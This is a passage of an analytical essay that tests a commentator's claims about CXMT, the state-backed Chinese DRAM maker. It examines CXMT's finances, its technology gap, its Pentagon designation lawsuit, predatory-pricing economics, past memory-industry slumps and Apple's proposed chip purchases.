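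"Indefinitely" therefore goes beyond the evidence. CXMT's backers have shown that they will support a growing company through several years of losses when they expect a large payoff. CXMT's accumulated loss at the end of 2025 was 36.7 billion yuan, less than it earned in the second quarter of 2026. The main public shareholders can't sell their shares until July 2029, three years after the listing, so they will probably still be shareholders if prices fall in 2028, but the restriction doesn't oblige them to put in more money.

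Akhter may have misidentified the source of CXMT's staying power, though. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated 254.8 billion yuan (about $38 billion) of cash, roughly thirteen times the whole group's loss in 2023. New fabs will use up much of that cash, and because CXMT is larger now, it would lose more in a slump than it did in 2023. Still, it could now fund itself through a long period of low prices before asking Hefei or Beijing for help. Its rivals have had a boom too, so their ability to survive a downturn needs a separate test.

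### How far behind its technology is

CXMT started with patents from Qimonda, the failed German memory maker. SemiAnalysis regards the patents, which were always going to expire, as a starting point. It attributes CXMT's later progress to its engineers, many of whom had worked for foreign chipmakers before returning to China.

Market share measures revenue, so it is a poor guide to how good those engineers' chips are. Akhter gives CXMT 7.7 percent of the market "in 2025", but according to 王, that is the research firm Omdia's figure for the fourth quarter only. CXMT had only 4 percent in the second quarter, so its share for the whole year must have been lower than 7.7 percent. Counterpoint's latest figure is 9 percent for the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than in the quarter before. 박 reports that Counterpoint thinks the share could fall further as competitors sell more HBM4, the newest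 generation of HBM.

The manufacturing process is a better measure. DRAM makers label successive generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, and each one packs more memory onto a wafer. ChinaTalk describes a gap of at least three generations between CXMT, which is at 1y or 1z, and the three large makers, which are perfecting 1c. A chip made on an older process can still meet a current JEDEC standard and work well in a phone. The lower output per wafer hardly matters at 2026 prices, as CXMT's profits show, but it would matter a great deal in a slump, when prices approach production costs.

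CXMT numbers its process generations differently, so they need not match other companies' generations. The draft prospectus describes four generations in mass production, and 杨 reports that engineering samples from a sixth passed verification in the third quarter of 2026. Working samples can be a long way from volume production, but the announcement suggests that the gap isn't fixed.

Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on the wafer, may keep CXMT behind. Export controls keep it from getting the advanced machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Without them, a chipmaker has to build up the finest patterns through repeated exposures on older machines, which adds steps, cost and chances for error. ChinaTalk doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines before 2030 and concludes that CXMT will stay well behind for years.

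That conclusion is reasonable but slightly overstated. Micron did not use EUV in production until its version of 1c, so a capable manufacturer can get as far as 1b with older machines. CXMT could in principle close much of the gap before it needed EUV, though at higher cost than a rival that has it. It would also need a steady supply of the older machines and other imported equipment, which further American restrictions could disrupt.

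CXMT is weakest in HBM. ChinaTalk expected it to use a fifth of its capacity for HBM in 2026, but that share was meant for HBM3, an older generation, and volume production had still not begun in late November. 陳 (2026) reported on October 30, in *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, that CXMT planned to begin mass-producing the improved HBM3E within two months. 陳 adds that "capacity" was only 20 to 30 percent, but that figure makes more sense as the yield, the share of finished stacks that work.

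A yield that low would make HBM a bad business. ChinaTalk estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM only when the yield of the vertical connections approaches 60 percent, and cites estimates that CXMT would not pass 40 percent before the end of 2026. One bad layer ruins the whole stack, so a 60 percent yield on eight layers requires each layer to succeed about 94 percent of the time, assuming failures are independent. At 86 percent per layer, the yield is only 30 percent.

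How CXMT allocates its wafers will be evidence of whether it is acting commercially or for the state. Every wafer it uses for HBM at such poor yields is one it could have sold as commodity DRAM at record margins. A purely commercial company might still give up that profit to learn. But if CXMT diverted a fifth of its capacity to HBM for years at poor yields, national policy would be the likelier explanation, which would support Akhter's view of the company as an instrument of the state.

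### The military designation and the lawsuit

The Pentagon first put CXMT on the Section 1260H list in January 2025, under the Biden administration. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company and withdrew the notice the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* gives a similar sequence of events. CXMT was on the list again when the Pentagon updated it on June 8, adding 65 entities and removing 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

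In its August lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington, CXMT calls the designation arbitrary, unsupported by evidence and a violation of due process, and denies any affiliation with the Chinese military. Coverage from the end of August reports no ruling; any later orders would appear on the court docket. Even if CXMT won on every claim, the purchasing ban in Section 5949 would remain in place. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that Congress wrote that ban separately.

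The government can put CXMT on the list without proving that it works for the army. Crowell & Moring explain that a company can be listed as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry, and that any one of several kinds of dealings with the Chinese government can qualify it. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The court checks whether the Pentagon described its evidence accurately and reasonably explained why that evidence meets the law's definition, but does not decide for itself whether the label fits.

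The Pentagon failed that test against WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. On August 7, 2026, Judge James Boasberg barred it from enforcing WuXi's designation while the case continues. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes what went wrong with each of the three reasons the Pentagon had given:

- The Pentagon said that a state aviation group owned 5.32 percent of WuXi. It had misread the share of one fund's portfolio invested in WuXi as a share of WuXi itself. The real stake was about 0.001 percent, worth some $200,000.
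- It linked WuXi to China's defense science agency through government approvals for drug studies, in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory.
- Its evidence of a tie to the Chinese army was one study at a military hospital. A European drug company had applied to run the study, and a WuXi subsidiary was again the outside laboratory.

Caixin (2025) notes that the phone maker Xiaomi won its challenge in 2021, under an older law. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's work in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder, and the judge found that evidence insufficient. The drone maker DJI lost its case. According to the law firm White & Case, the court found parts of the Pentagon's reasoning imperfect but thought there was enough evidence to uphold the designation. A designation can therefore stand despite some mistakes by the Pentagon if a sufficient reason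 remains.

CXMT is worse placed than WuXi in two ways: the state's ownership is large, and CXMT's own filings document it. An arithmetic error is therefore unlikely to decide the case. Whether such ownership satisfies the law is unsettled. Mark Shi, a Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), expects the case to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough. The government's stated case against CXMT is one sentence long, according to Notebookcheck's *Pentagon faces CXMT lawsuit over 'incorrect' military label*. Its case against WuXi was equally short, but a short justification can stand if the record behind it is sound.

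CXMT would also have difficulty showing harm. WuXi won a preliminary injunction partly because its customers had canceled, paused or moved work within weeks of the designation. In July, CXMT told investors in its listing document that the designation would not seriously affect its operations, and its order book is full through 2027. Government lawyers will surely quote that statement if CXMT asks for an injunction. CXMT could still win a final judgment, which doesn't require showing the same urgent harm, but the Pentagon could then designate it again with a better explanation, as Boasberg expressly allowed in WuXi's case.

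For judging Akhter's advice, the legal label matters less than three issues it tends to run together: state ownership, military use and military control. State ownership is well established. Some Chinese military computers probably contain CXMT memory, because it follows common standards and CXMT sells much of it through distributors. But the same could be true of memory from Samsung or Micron, and such use would not show that CXMT designs anything for the army. None of CXMT's largest shareholders, and none of the bodies that nominate its directors, is a military organization. Moolenaar and Whitesides claim that purchases subsidize the Chinese army. Supporting that claim would require evidence of military control or specific military work, and the public case against CXMT contains neither.

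## Testing whether state money could drive out rival memory makers

CXMT has patient public owners and, since the 2026 boom, plenty of its own cash. Akhter's central claim, that "capital is the attack vector", depends on what this money could do to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron once prices fall. State money could plausibly make the next slump deeper and longer, and cause the three companies to lose market share and invest less. The case that it could put one of them out of business is much weaker.

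### Why memory makers keep producing at a loss

Much of the cost of a memory chip is the cost of the fab, which the owner bears whether or not the fab is running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gigabyte of DRAM costs $3 to make: $1.20 for materials, power and labor, and $1.80 for its share of the building and machines. If the market price drops to $2, the maker loses $1 on every gigabyte. It still does better by producing, because stopping would save $1.20 and give up $2. It would lose less by stopping only if the price fell below $1.20. Every maker faces the same choice, so a glut can go on long after the whole industry has started losing money.

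"Selling below cost" can therefore mean two things. At $2, the maker sells below its full cost but above its running cost, which is common in a bad year. At $1, it sells below its running cost too and would lose less by stopping, so whoever covers the loss must have another reason to want the chips made. Akhter doesn't separate the two when he writes that CXMT could keep up below-cost prices indefinitely. CXMT's 2024 loss was of the first kind, since its operations still brought in cash that year.

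A slump also interrupts investment. A maker that stops buying equipment for two years comes out with higher costs than a rival that kept buying. Akhter expects the three large makers to be the ones that stop. They could fall well behind without any of them going bankrupt.

### When a rival with deeper pockets can win

In the simplest account of a price war, two firms sell at a loss until the one with less money fails, and the survivor then raises its prices. Economists have long objected that if the weaker firm is sound, lenders should be willing to lend it enough to survive the war, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to start one.

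Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why lenders might not help a firm under attack. Investors can't fully check how managers use their money, so they discipline managers by committing to cut off funding if results are poor. That commitment gives a rival a reason to make the results poor, for example by starting a price war. The attack pays if the added chance of driving the firm out, multiplied by what its exit is worth to the rival, exceeds the profit the rival gives up. If a price war raised the chance of exit by 20 percentage points and the exit were worth $50 billion, the attack would pay as long as the rival gave up less than $10 billion in profit. Investors can discourage an attack by funding the firm more generously, but its managers then have less reason to perform well, so the best contract balances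 the two risks.

Micron matches the target reasonably well because it depends on private investors, but CXMT matches the attacker less well. In Poitevin's *Financial Signalling and the "Deep Pocket" Argument* (1989), an established firm attacks a newcomer that has borrowed heavily. Akhter reverses the roles, giving the newcomer the deeper pockets. The logic still works, but CXMT has higher costs than the firms it would be attacking.

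CXMT would also have to share the gains from a price war with its remaining rivals, which would make the war a poor investment for a private company. If Micron left the market and its customers moved to Samsung, SK Hynix and CXMT in proportion to those companies' sales in the second quarter of 2026, CXMT would gain about 3 of Micron's 23 percentage points of market share. The two Korean companies would get the other 20 without having paid for the price war.

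A private company that cuts prices to drive out rivals has to earn back its losses later, but a government might not. Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* decision in 1993, American courts have required anyone alleging predatory pricing to show that the company was likely to recover those losses. Beijing could regard a secure supply of memory, or leverage over other countries, as enough of a return. But a government that only wanted its own memory industry, and didn't care what happened to Micron, would also keep CXMT running through a slump. Micron would suffer about the same damage in both cases, so Beijing's intentions matter less to Micron than how much memory CXMT sells.

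Akhter treats a rescue of Micron mainly as a cost. He allows that Washington might step in, as it did for Intel, but doubts that this would guarantee Micron's survival and expects that Washington would have to pay again. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, though, reliable funding protects a firm partly by removing rivals' reason to attack it. If Beijing believed that Washington would refinance Micron, it would have less to gain from a price war, and Washington might never have to pay. The drawback, as in the model, is that Micron's managers could take larger risks at public expense.

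State money can also do harm without a price war. In *Foundational Chips*, testimony on the site of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, the chip historian Chris Miller warns that subsidized Chinese capacity deters Western companies from building. He is writing about older types of chip, but his reasoning also applies to DRAM. Western companies time new fabs to expected demand, while Chinese managers may earn more credit for building a fab than for making a profit. Miller's example is SMIC, where a co-chief executive predicted excess capacity and promptly announced an 18 percent increase in capital spending.

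### What experience is worth

Memory makers produce a smaller share of faulty chips as they gain experience. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty, but that can later fall below 10 percent. If the resulting savings were large and stayed inside the company, a subsidy that increased CXMT's production would also give it a lasting cost advantage.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much experience lowers production costs, using quarterly shipments from 32 DRAM makers between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition. On average, each doubling of experience cut the cost of a chip by 20 percent. A chip that cost $10 to make would cost $8 after one doubling and $6.40 after two.

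A company also learned from its competitors' production, though each chip it made itself taught it about three times as much as a chip made by someone else. Rivals abroad were as useful to learn from as rivals at home. In rough form:

*experience = own past output + 0.3 × everyone else's past output*

*unit cost is proportional to experience^(−0.32)*

In an invented market with 100 units of past output, suppose a newcomer made 10 and a leader made 35, and each unit made by others adds 0.3 as much to a company's experience as one of its own. The newcomer's experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, and the leader's is 35 + 0.3 × 65 = 54.5. The newcomer's costs are then about 13 percent higher than the leader's. If companies learned only from their own production, the gap would be 50 percent. Much of what CXMT learns from subsidized production would likewise reach its competitors, and much of what they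 know has reached CXMT.

In newer research on chipmaking, Goldberg and Juhász also find large spillovers across borders, but they attribute them to deliberate choices by companies, which can withhold technology as well as share it.

Learning also gives companies an innocent reason to sell below cost. If making a chip today costs $5 and the experience will save $1 later, selling it for $4.50 is good business. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM makers, confirms that they plan production with future savings in mind. It finds smaller learning effects than earlier work did, because it accounts for companies making several products at once, and shows that the effects are strongest early in a chip's life. Low prices on a new type of memory are therefore poor evidence of an attempt to drive out rivals, but they become better evidence as the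 memory matures and there is less left to learn.

Akhter expects each slump to move more of the market to CXMT for good. The result that counts most against him is Irwin and Klenow's finding that experience with one generation of DRAM lowered costs appreciably in the next in only two cases out of seven. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered successfully without experience of the older chip, and five left. Since a generation lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived.

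Their data stop in 1992, though, when an average of 18 companies made each type of chip and new ones kept entering the market. Fabs are now so expensive that a maker that leaves is unlikely to return, and few others could replace it. Capital is a bigger barrier to entry than experience, so it supports the slogan in Akhter's essay better than the learning curve does.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, though the sales volume is roughly CXMT's in 2026. A commercial maker and a state-backed maker each sell 1 billion gigabytes a quarter and start the slump with $10 billion in cash. The commercial maker spends $3 per gigabyte: $2 on running costs and $1 on new equipment. When the price falls to $2.50, it loses 50 cents per gigabyte, or $0.5 billion a quarter. At that rate, its cash lasts 20 quarters, or five years.

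The state-backed maker's costs are 30 percent higher, at $3.90 per gigabyte. This handicap is realistic, because Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT spends over 30 percent more than the three large makers on each bit of DDR5.

| Price and state aid | Commercial maker's loss per quarter | Commercial maker lasts | State-backed maker's loss per quarter, after aid | State-backed maker lasts |
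|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50, no aid, equal costs | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters |
| $2.50, no aid | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters | $1.4 billion | 7 quarters |
| $2.50, aid of $0.5 billion a quarter | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters | $0.9 billion | 11 quarters |
| $2.50, aid of $0.9 billion a quarter | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters |
| $2.50, aid of $1.4 billion a quarter | $0.5 billion | 20 quarters | none | no limit |
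| $2.00, no aid | $1.0 billion | 10 quarters | $1.9 billion | 5 quarters |

Except in the first row, the state-backed maker has the higher costs. A 30 percent handicap nearly triples its losses, because the price covers most of each company's costs and the whole handicap adds to the shortfall. To let it last as long as its rival, the state has to pay the cost gap of 90 cents on every gigabyte, which comes to $0.9 billion a quarter, or $18 billion over 20 quarters. China could afford that. *Foundational Chips* puts the country's latest national chip fund at $47.5 billion, though that money has to serve the whole industry.

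But five years is a very long slump. After two years at $2.50, the commercial maker would have used $4 billion of its $10 billion and would be in no danger. The state-backed maker would have lost $11.2 billion, so it would need only $1.2 billion in aid to survive. Keeping a high-cost maker alive through an ordinary slump therefore takes much less aid than helping it outlast a low-cost rival.

The commercial maker can also protect itself by pausing purchases of new equipment. It then spends $2 per gigabyte, sells at $2.50, and can keep operating as long as the price holds. But if the state keeps paying for a competitor's new equipment, the 30 percent cost gap begins to close, and the commercial maker enters the next slump in a weaker position. The three large makers are more likely to face this danger than to run out of money.

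### What happened in earlier slumps

Irwin and Klenow's 32 companies, which sold DRAM on the open market, included sixteen American, ten Japanese, three South Korean and three European firms. Only three of them still make it on a large scale: Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, formerly Hyundai's chip business. State money played some part in several of the exits and rescues, but there is no good evidence in any of the best-known cases that a government paid a company to sell below cost until a rival failed.

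**The American exits of the 1980s** come closest to a case of state money driving out rival memory makers. Intel, which had made its name in DRAM, gave it up in 1985 as Japanese companies expanded. The Japanese government had organized joint research, and the state-owned telephone company, NTT, had passed chip designs and production methods to the companies at little cost. The companies also belonged to large electronics groups that could carry losses for years without public money. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese companies neither learned faster, as was popularly believed, nor started with lower costs. State help probably contributed to the American exits, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the groups' wealth and good manufacturing.

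The United States responded with the 1986 semiconductor agreement, under which the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to cut output. After the United States retaliated in 1987 for Japan's failure to comply, the agreement had the same effect as raising Japanese producers' costs by about 25 percent for two older generations of chips, but only about 6 percent for the newest, according to Irwin and Klenow. The agreement helped the remaining makers by raising prices, including for Samsung, which it did not bind, but it did not bring Intel back to DRAM.

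**The ten suppliers of 1995** held about 80 percent of the market, by Akhter's count, and six have since left: Hitachi, IBM, LG, Mitsubishi, NEC and Texas Instruments. Most left by selling or merging their memory businesses. Texas Instruments sold its business to Micron, LG's went to Hyundai in a merger that the South Korean government pushed for, and Hitachi, Mitsubishi and NEC combined theirs in Elpida. Losses drove the consolidation, and the state's clearest role in it was promoting mergers.

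Hynix is the best precedent for what Beijing might do. The company, formed from the Hyundai and LG businesses, could not pay its debts in 2001. Its creditors, including state-owned banks, extended its loans, lent it more and swapped debt for shares. Micron and its German competitor Infineon complained of subsidies. In 2003 the United States imposed a duty of 44.29 percent on Hynix's Korean-made DRAM, and the European Union imposed one of 34.8 percent. Japan followed in 2006 with 27.2 percent. Hynix survived anyway, partly because it could supply American customers from a fab in Oregon.

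The state-linked rescue kept in business a competitor that might otherwise have closed or sold its memory operations to Micron, which had tried to buy them in 2002. The extra supply must have made the next slump somewhat worse for other memory makers. The rescued company now leads the world in HBM and is one of the three makers that Akhter wants to protect from state-backed competition.

**Qimonda**, formerly Infineon's memory division, shows that state money may achieve little when it comes late. Akhter writes that Germany extended it "multiple bailout packages". The main one, which included a loan from the state of Saxony, was still incomplete when Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the financial crisis and the memory slump that followed. Qimonda had also kept an older memory cell design too long and was still switching to the one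 its larger rivals used. Competition from the rescued Hynix contributed to its failure, but nobody has shown how much.

**Elpida** received 30 billion yen of public money but went bankrupt less than three years later, in February 2012. The aid was small compared with its debts of nearly 450 billion yen, and a strong yen was making its chips expensive abroad. Micron bought the company in 2013 and kept its fabs running, so the market lost a competitor but America's allies kept the capacity.

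Akhter uses Qimonda and Elpida to show that public support can't overcome a downturn. That is a fair reading of both cases, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that public support will make CXMT unbeatable. The cases are consistent if the amount and timing of the money matter more than its source. Hynix got enough in time to survive. CXMT has had far more patient backing than Qimonda or Elpida did, so it is reasonable to expect it to survive, but that gives little reason to expect its competitors to fail.

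### Could the fourth-largest maker set the price floor?

Akhter predicts that CXMT "will dictate the pricing floor" in the next downturn. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because a company with higher costs can't undercut its rivals without losing more money than they do. A stronger version of the claim is about output. In a normal slump, prices stop falling when the makers with the highest costs cut output or close. If the state keeps CXMT producing at any price, the other makers have to cut output instead.

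How much this would lower the price depends on CXMT's size and on how buyers respond. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to ship 12 percent of the world's DRAM in 2027, measured in bits. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 1.8 percent. On that assumption, the market price with CXMT at full output would be about 7 percent lower than if it closed, a difference very unlikely to make Samsung fail.

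Their figure comes from research on the 1970s and 1980s, and buyers now seem to respond much less to price in the short run. Wang and colleagues estimated the shortfall in 2026 at under 10 percent of demand, yet prices more than quadrupled. If a 1 percent fall in price raised sales by only 0.3 percent (an invented figure), CXMT staying in the market would lower the price by 35 percent, which could turn a mild slump into a severe one. A response this low is probably closer to the truth early in a slump, when customers are using up their stocks and won't buy more just because memory is cheap.

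CXMT is unlikely to cause the next glut by itself, though. Wang and colleagues' forecasts of new capacity for 2026 to 2028 add up as follows:

| Maker | New capacity, thousand wafers a month | Share of the four makers' total |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 235 | 27% |
| CXMT | 235 | 27% |
| SK Hynix | 210 | 25% |
| Samsung | 175 | 20% |

The three large makers account for almost three-quarters of the new wafers and a larger share of the new memory, because each of their wafers yields more. State direction could still make China's contribution larger than these figures suggest. Shilov cites Citrini Research's analysis that Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its technology with three other Chinese makers, which a company concerned only with its own profits would not willingly do.

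The date of the next slump is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026), from early September, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent from 2026 to 2028. The firm considers a gradual price decline unlikely for at least a year and a half because of the long-term agreements, which suggests that a decline would start in spring 2028 at the earliest. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also identifies a risk of overcapacity after the shortage.

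### How fragile are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron?

Qimonda and Elpida were weak when their last slumps began, but the three large makers will probably enter the next slump richer than any memory company has ever been. Wang and colleagues put operating margins in the first quarter of 2026 at 84 percent for Micron, 81 percent for Samsung, 73 percent for SK Hynix and 70 percent for CXMT.

Micron is the one to test because it is the smallest of the three in DRAM. Its share of the industry's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $36 billion, which at the first quarter's margin would mean an operating profit of roughly $30 billion. Its net loss in its 2023 financial year, the worst of the last slump, was $5.8 billion, or about a fifth of that profit.

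Micron won't have all of those profits left when prices fall, because its new American fabs will absorb much of the money and shareholders will want some of the rest. A company that has spent its boom profits on half-finished fabs can quickly run short of cash. Micron would most likely respond by delaying the fabs, as memory makers have done before, and state-backed competition would do the most harm by causing such delays. If CXMT kept building through 2028 and 2029 while Micron postponed, the United States would still have its DRAM maker but might not get all the factories it had been counting on.

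### The price-fixing record and the case for a fourth competitor

The three large makers are less sympathetic as victims because they have fixed prices themselves. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by cooperating. Akhter acknowledges the price-fixing and adds that the makers' reluctance to overbuild contributed to the shortage.

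Proving that they coordinated later has been much harder. Companies in a concentrated market may legally watch each other and make the same move, as long as they don't agree to do so. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) recounts that federal courts twice declined to infer an agreement from the makers' parallel production cuts. When consumers and small businesses sued again in June 2026, the makers called the suit a "repackaged version" of a case they had already won, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

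Judge Noël Wise disagreed, and on November 14 she let the new suit go ahead. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) gives her reasons. She didn't hold the move to HBM alone against the makers, because HBM was more profitable at the time. She gave more weight to the claim that in January 2026 all three began vetting their customers with nearly identical questions. She also found it suspicious that all three had failed to expand despite record prices and had decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, an older memory still in wide use. None of this is proven, and as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* notes, the ruling does not mean that the companies are guilty.

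The makers said they dropped DDR4 because they feared Chinese competition. The judge set that explanation aside because it was not in the complaint. If it is true, it is a small, recent example of what Akhter describes, in which Chinese output leads all three makers to leave part of the market. The makers did not necessarily lose by leaving, since they moved their capacity to more profitable memory, but their customers had to look for another supplier.

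The Internet Governance Project thinks the argument over collusion misses the larger problem, which is that American policy already keeps the three makers' customers from turning to CXMT, so the makers don't need a cartel. It adds that Micron has lobbied for years for restrictions on Chinese competitors. It predicts that the shortage of ordinary memory would end almost overnight if Apple could sign a large contract with CXMT. That would not have worked in 2026, because other customers had already taken CXMT's output. The Project also cites reports of CXMT memory selling in some channels far below the usual price, but Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's average price in the first quarter was only 5 to 10 percent below its competitors'.

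The objection has more force in a slump. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023. Such cuts would not raise prices if a large fourth maker kept producing and filled the gap. Akhter would see that maker as an instrument of the Chinese state, while a computer company would welcome competition it had lacked for years. CXMT's running costs would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these views. Any memory maker in a slump keeps producing mature types of memory if prices are above its running costs. The charge of predation would be much stronger if CXMT sold them below those costs for several quarters while Hefei or Beijing paid for new fabs.

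Keeping CXMT out of American products would have less effect than either side expects. In a slump, CXMT's sales to Chinese customers would still leave its competitors with unsold chips, which would push prices down everywhere. A purchasing ban would therefore only partly protect Micron from CXMT's output, and the three large makers would not regain full control over prices.

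## Weighing what Apple's business would give CXMT and Beijing

CXMT would still have its Chinese customers in a slump even if Apple bought nothing. The case against Apple's plan therefore depends on what Apple would add in revenue, engineering help, and a reputation that attracts other buyers. The revenue would be small next to what CXMT already earns, and export controls limit the engineering help. Reputation matters more, as Akhter argues, but CXMT has already gained some from the news of Apple's interest.

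### Apple's request and Washington's answer

Apple's request became public on June 27, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, relayed a Financial Times report that Apple had approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier, seeking a guarantee that it would not put CXMT on the Entity List. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, made the case to administration officials himself. He proposed using Chinese memory only in devices sold in China, which would leave more chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for products sold elsewhere.

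By early July Apple was running qualification tests on the chips but had not committed to buying them, according to a Financial Times report summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Begins Testing Controversial Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that the tests covered iPhones and MacBooks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026).

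Seven senators from both parties objected in a letter to Cook, which Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks, Democratic Leader Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* (2026) published on July 30. They asked Apple to promise that no product sold anywhere would contain memory from CXMT or YMTC. They also asked what Apple had told CXMT about its products during the tests, and whether Apple had asked American or allied makers for more memory. They wanted a reply by August 21. Four of the seven signers listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* had local interests at stake, since they represent Indiana, New York or Idaho, where SK Hynix or Micron is investing. Micron's executives were also lobbying against Apple's plan, according to 박's *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (2026).

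On August 14, the day after Akhter's essay appeared, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor" of the plan. Stanciuc recounts that Lutnick answered "Plainly" when asked whether he had told Apple so. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests to the Journal. He said in such a shortage "we have to look at all options", including pressing existing suppliers to make more memory in the United States.

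Little had changed by the autumn. In late August, AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) reported a rumor that President Trump was saving his approval for talks with Xi Jinping, but doubted it. On September 8, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea. On November 19, Williams's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026) described American companies weighing their short-term need for DRAM against longer-term concerns. Coverage up to then mentions no purchase by Apple, no assurance from the government and no reply to the senators.

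Akhter groups Apple with Dell and HP as companies "currently evaluating" CXMT, but HP and Acer had already begun using CXMT's memory in laptops sold outside the United States, according to the Journal's report. Much less is known about Dell. Neither the Journal's report nor Nikkei Asia's, a few days earlier, named it among the companies already using the chips. In May, The Wire China (2026) quoted the analyst Ray Wang on "increasing interest" in CXMT among American companies in general.

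### What Apple's orders would be worth

Apple's devices for China need 600 million gigabytes of memory a year, which would cost $9.1 billion at the third quarter's average price of about $15.20 per gigabyte.

The gain to CXMT would be far smaller. With its fabs full, it would gain only the difference between Apple's price and what the displaced customer had been paying. If Apple paid 5 percent more, CXMT would take in an extra $0.46 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its sales.

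In a slump, CXMT would have unsold chips, so an order from Apple would add to its sales without displacing other buyers. But the price would be much lower. At $1.78 per gigabyte, the lowest price between 2015 and 2025, the same 600 million gigabytes would bring in $1.1 billion a year. That would help a company losing money, but it is small compared with the cash CXMT's operations generated in the boom, and it would not decide whether CXMT survived.

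CXMT doesn't seem to have been eager for Apple's money. In early August, MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) relayed a trade press report that Apple had asked for a lower price on LPDDR5X, a type of phone memory, and that CXMT had refused, keeping its price at or above what the Korean makers charged. The report attributes the refusal to the higher costs of CXMT's older machines, which supposedly leave no room for a discount, but that is hard to believe given CXMT's profit margins. Huawei and Xiaomi had also already taken most of CXMT's output under long-term contracts at high prices, according to the same report, which is a better explanation.

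### What a supplier learns from qualification

A memory chip can meet the JEDEC standard and still fail in a particular phone. During qualification, the device maker typically tests samples at different temperatures and voltages and checks that chips from later production runs behave like the samples. Apple's recent processors are sensitive to momentary voltage spikes, according to a report summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Clings to Samsung as RAM Prices Soar*, so its suppliers must deliver memory that performs identically across very large production runs.

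The supplier can learn a lot from its failures. If chips from one batch fail when hot and chips from the next don't, its engineers know to look for what changed in the factory between the two. ChinaTalk expects Apple to help further, with its engineers working alongside CXMT's until CXMT's phone memory beats the standard on heat and consistency. It also says these improvements would carry over directly to HBM. Some probably would, because more uniform chips make better layers. But CXMT would learn little from making phone memory about the vertical connections between those layers.

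Export controls limit how much help Apple can give CXMT. Sending blueprints or controlled technical information to an advanced chip factory in China requires a Commerce Department license, which the department's policy is to refuse in most cases, according to Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026). Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer, told the Journal that Apple could buy CXMT's standard chips and negotiate the price, but could not order chips made to its own specifications.

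How much this restricts Apple depends on how standard its memory is, and accounts differ. MacRumors writes that Apple usually has memory configured for its processors, so using off-the-shelf chips could mean reworking some hardware or accepting lower performance. If that's right, CXMT would need exactly the information that Apple can't send without a license. But Khan told the Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in memory, which would mean that CXMT needs little from Apple's engineers and would learn little from them. Either way, CXMT could lawfully learn only a modest amount from Apple, though test results alone could be useful to it. The public record doesn't show what Apple has shared.

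ChinaTalk raises this danger but concludes that it is small, because Chinese phone, computer and cloud companies have already qualified CXMT and pushed it beyond the industry's minimum requirements. It says Apple might "move the needle a bit". That seems right. Akhter hardly mentions engineering help, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

### A reference from Apple

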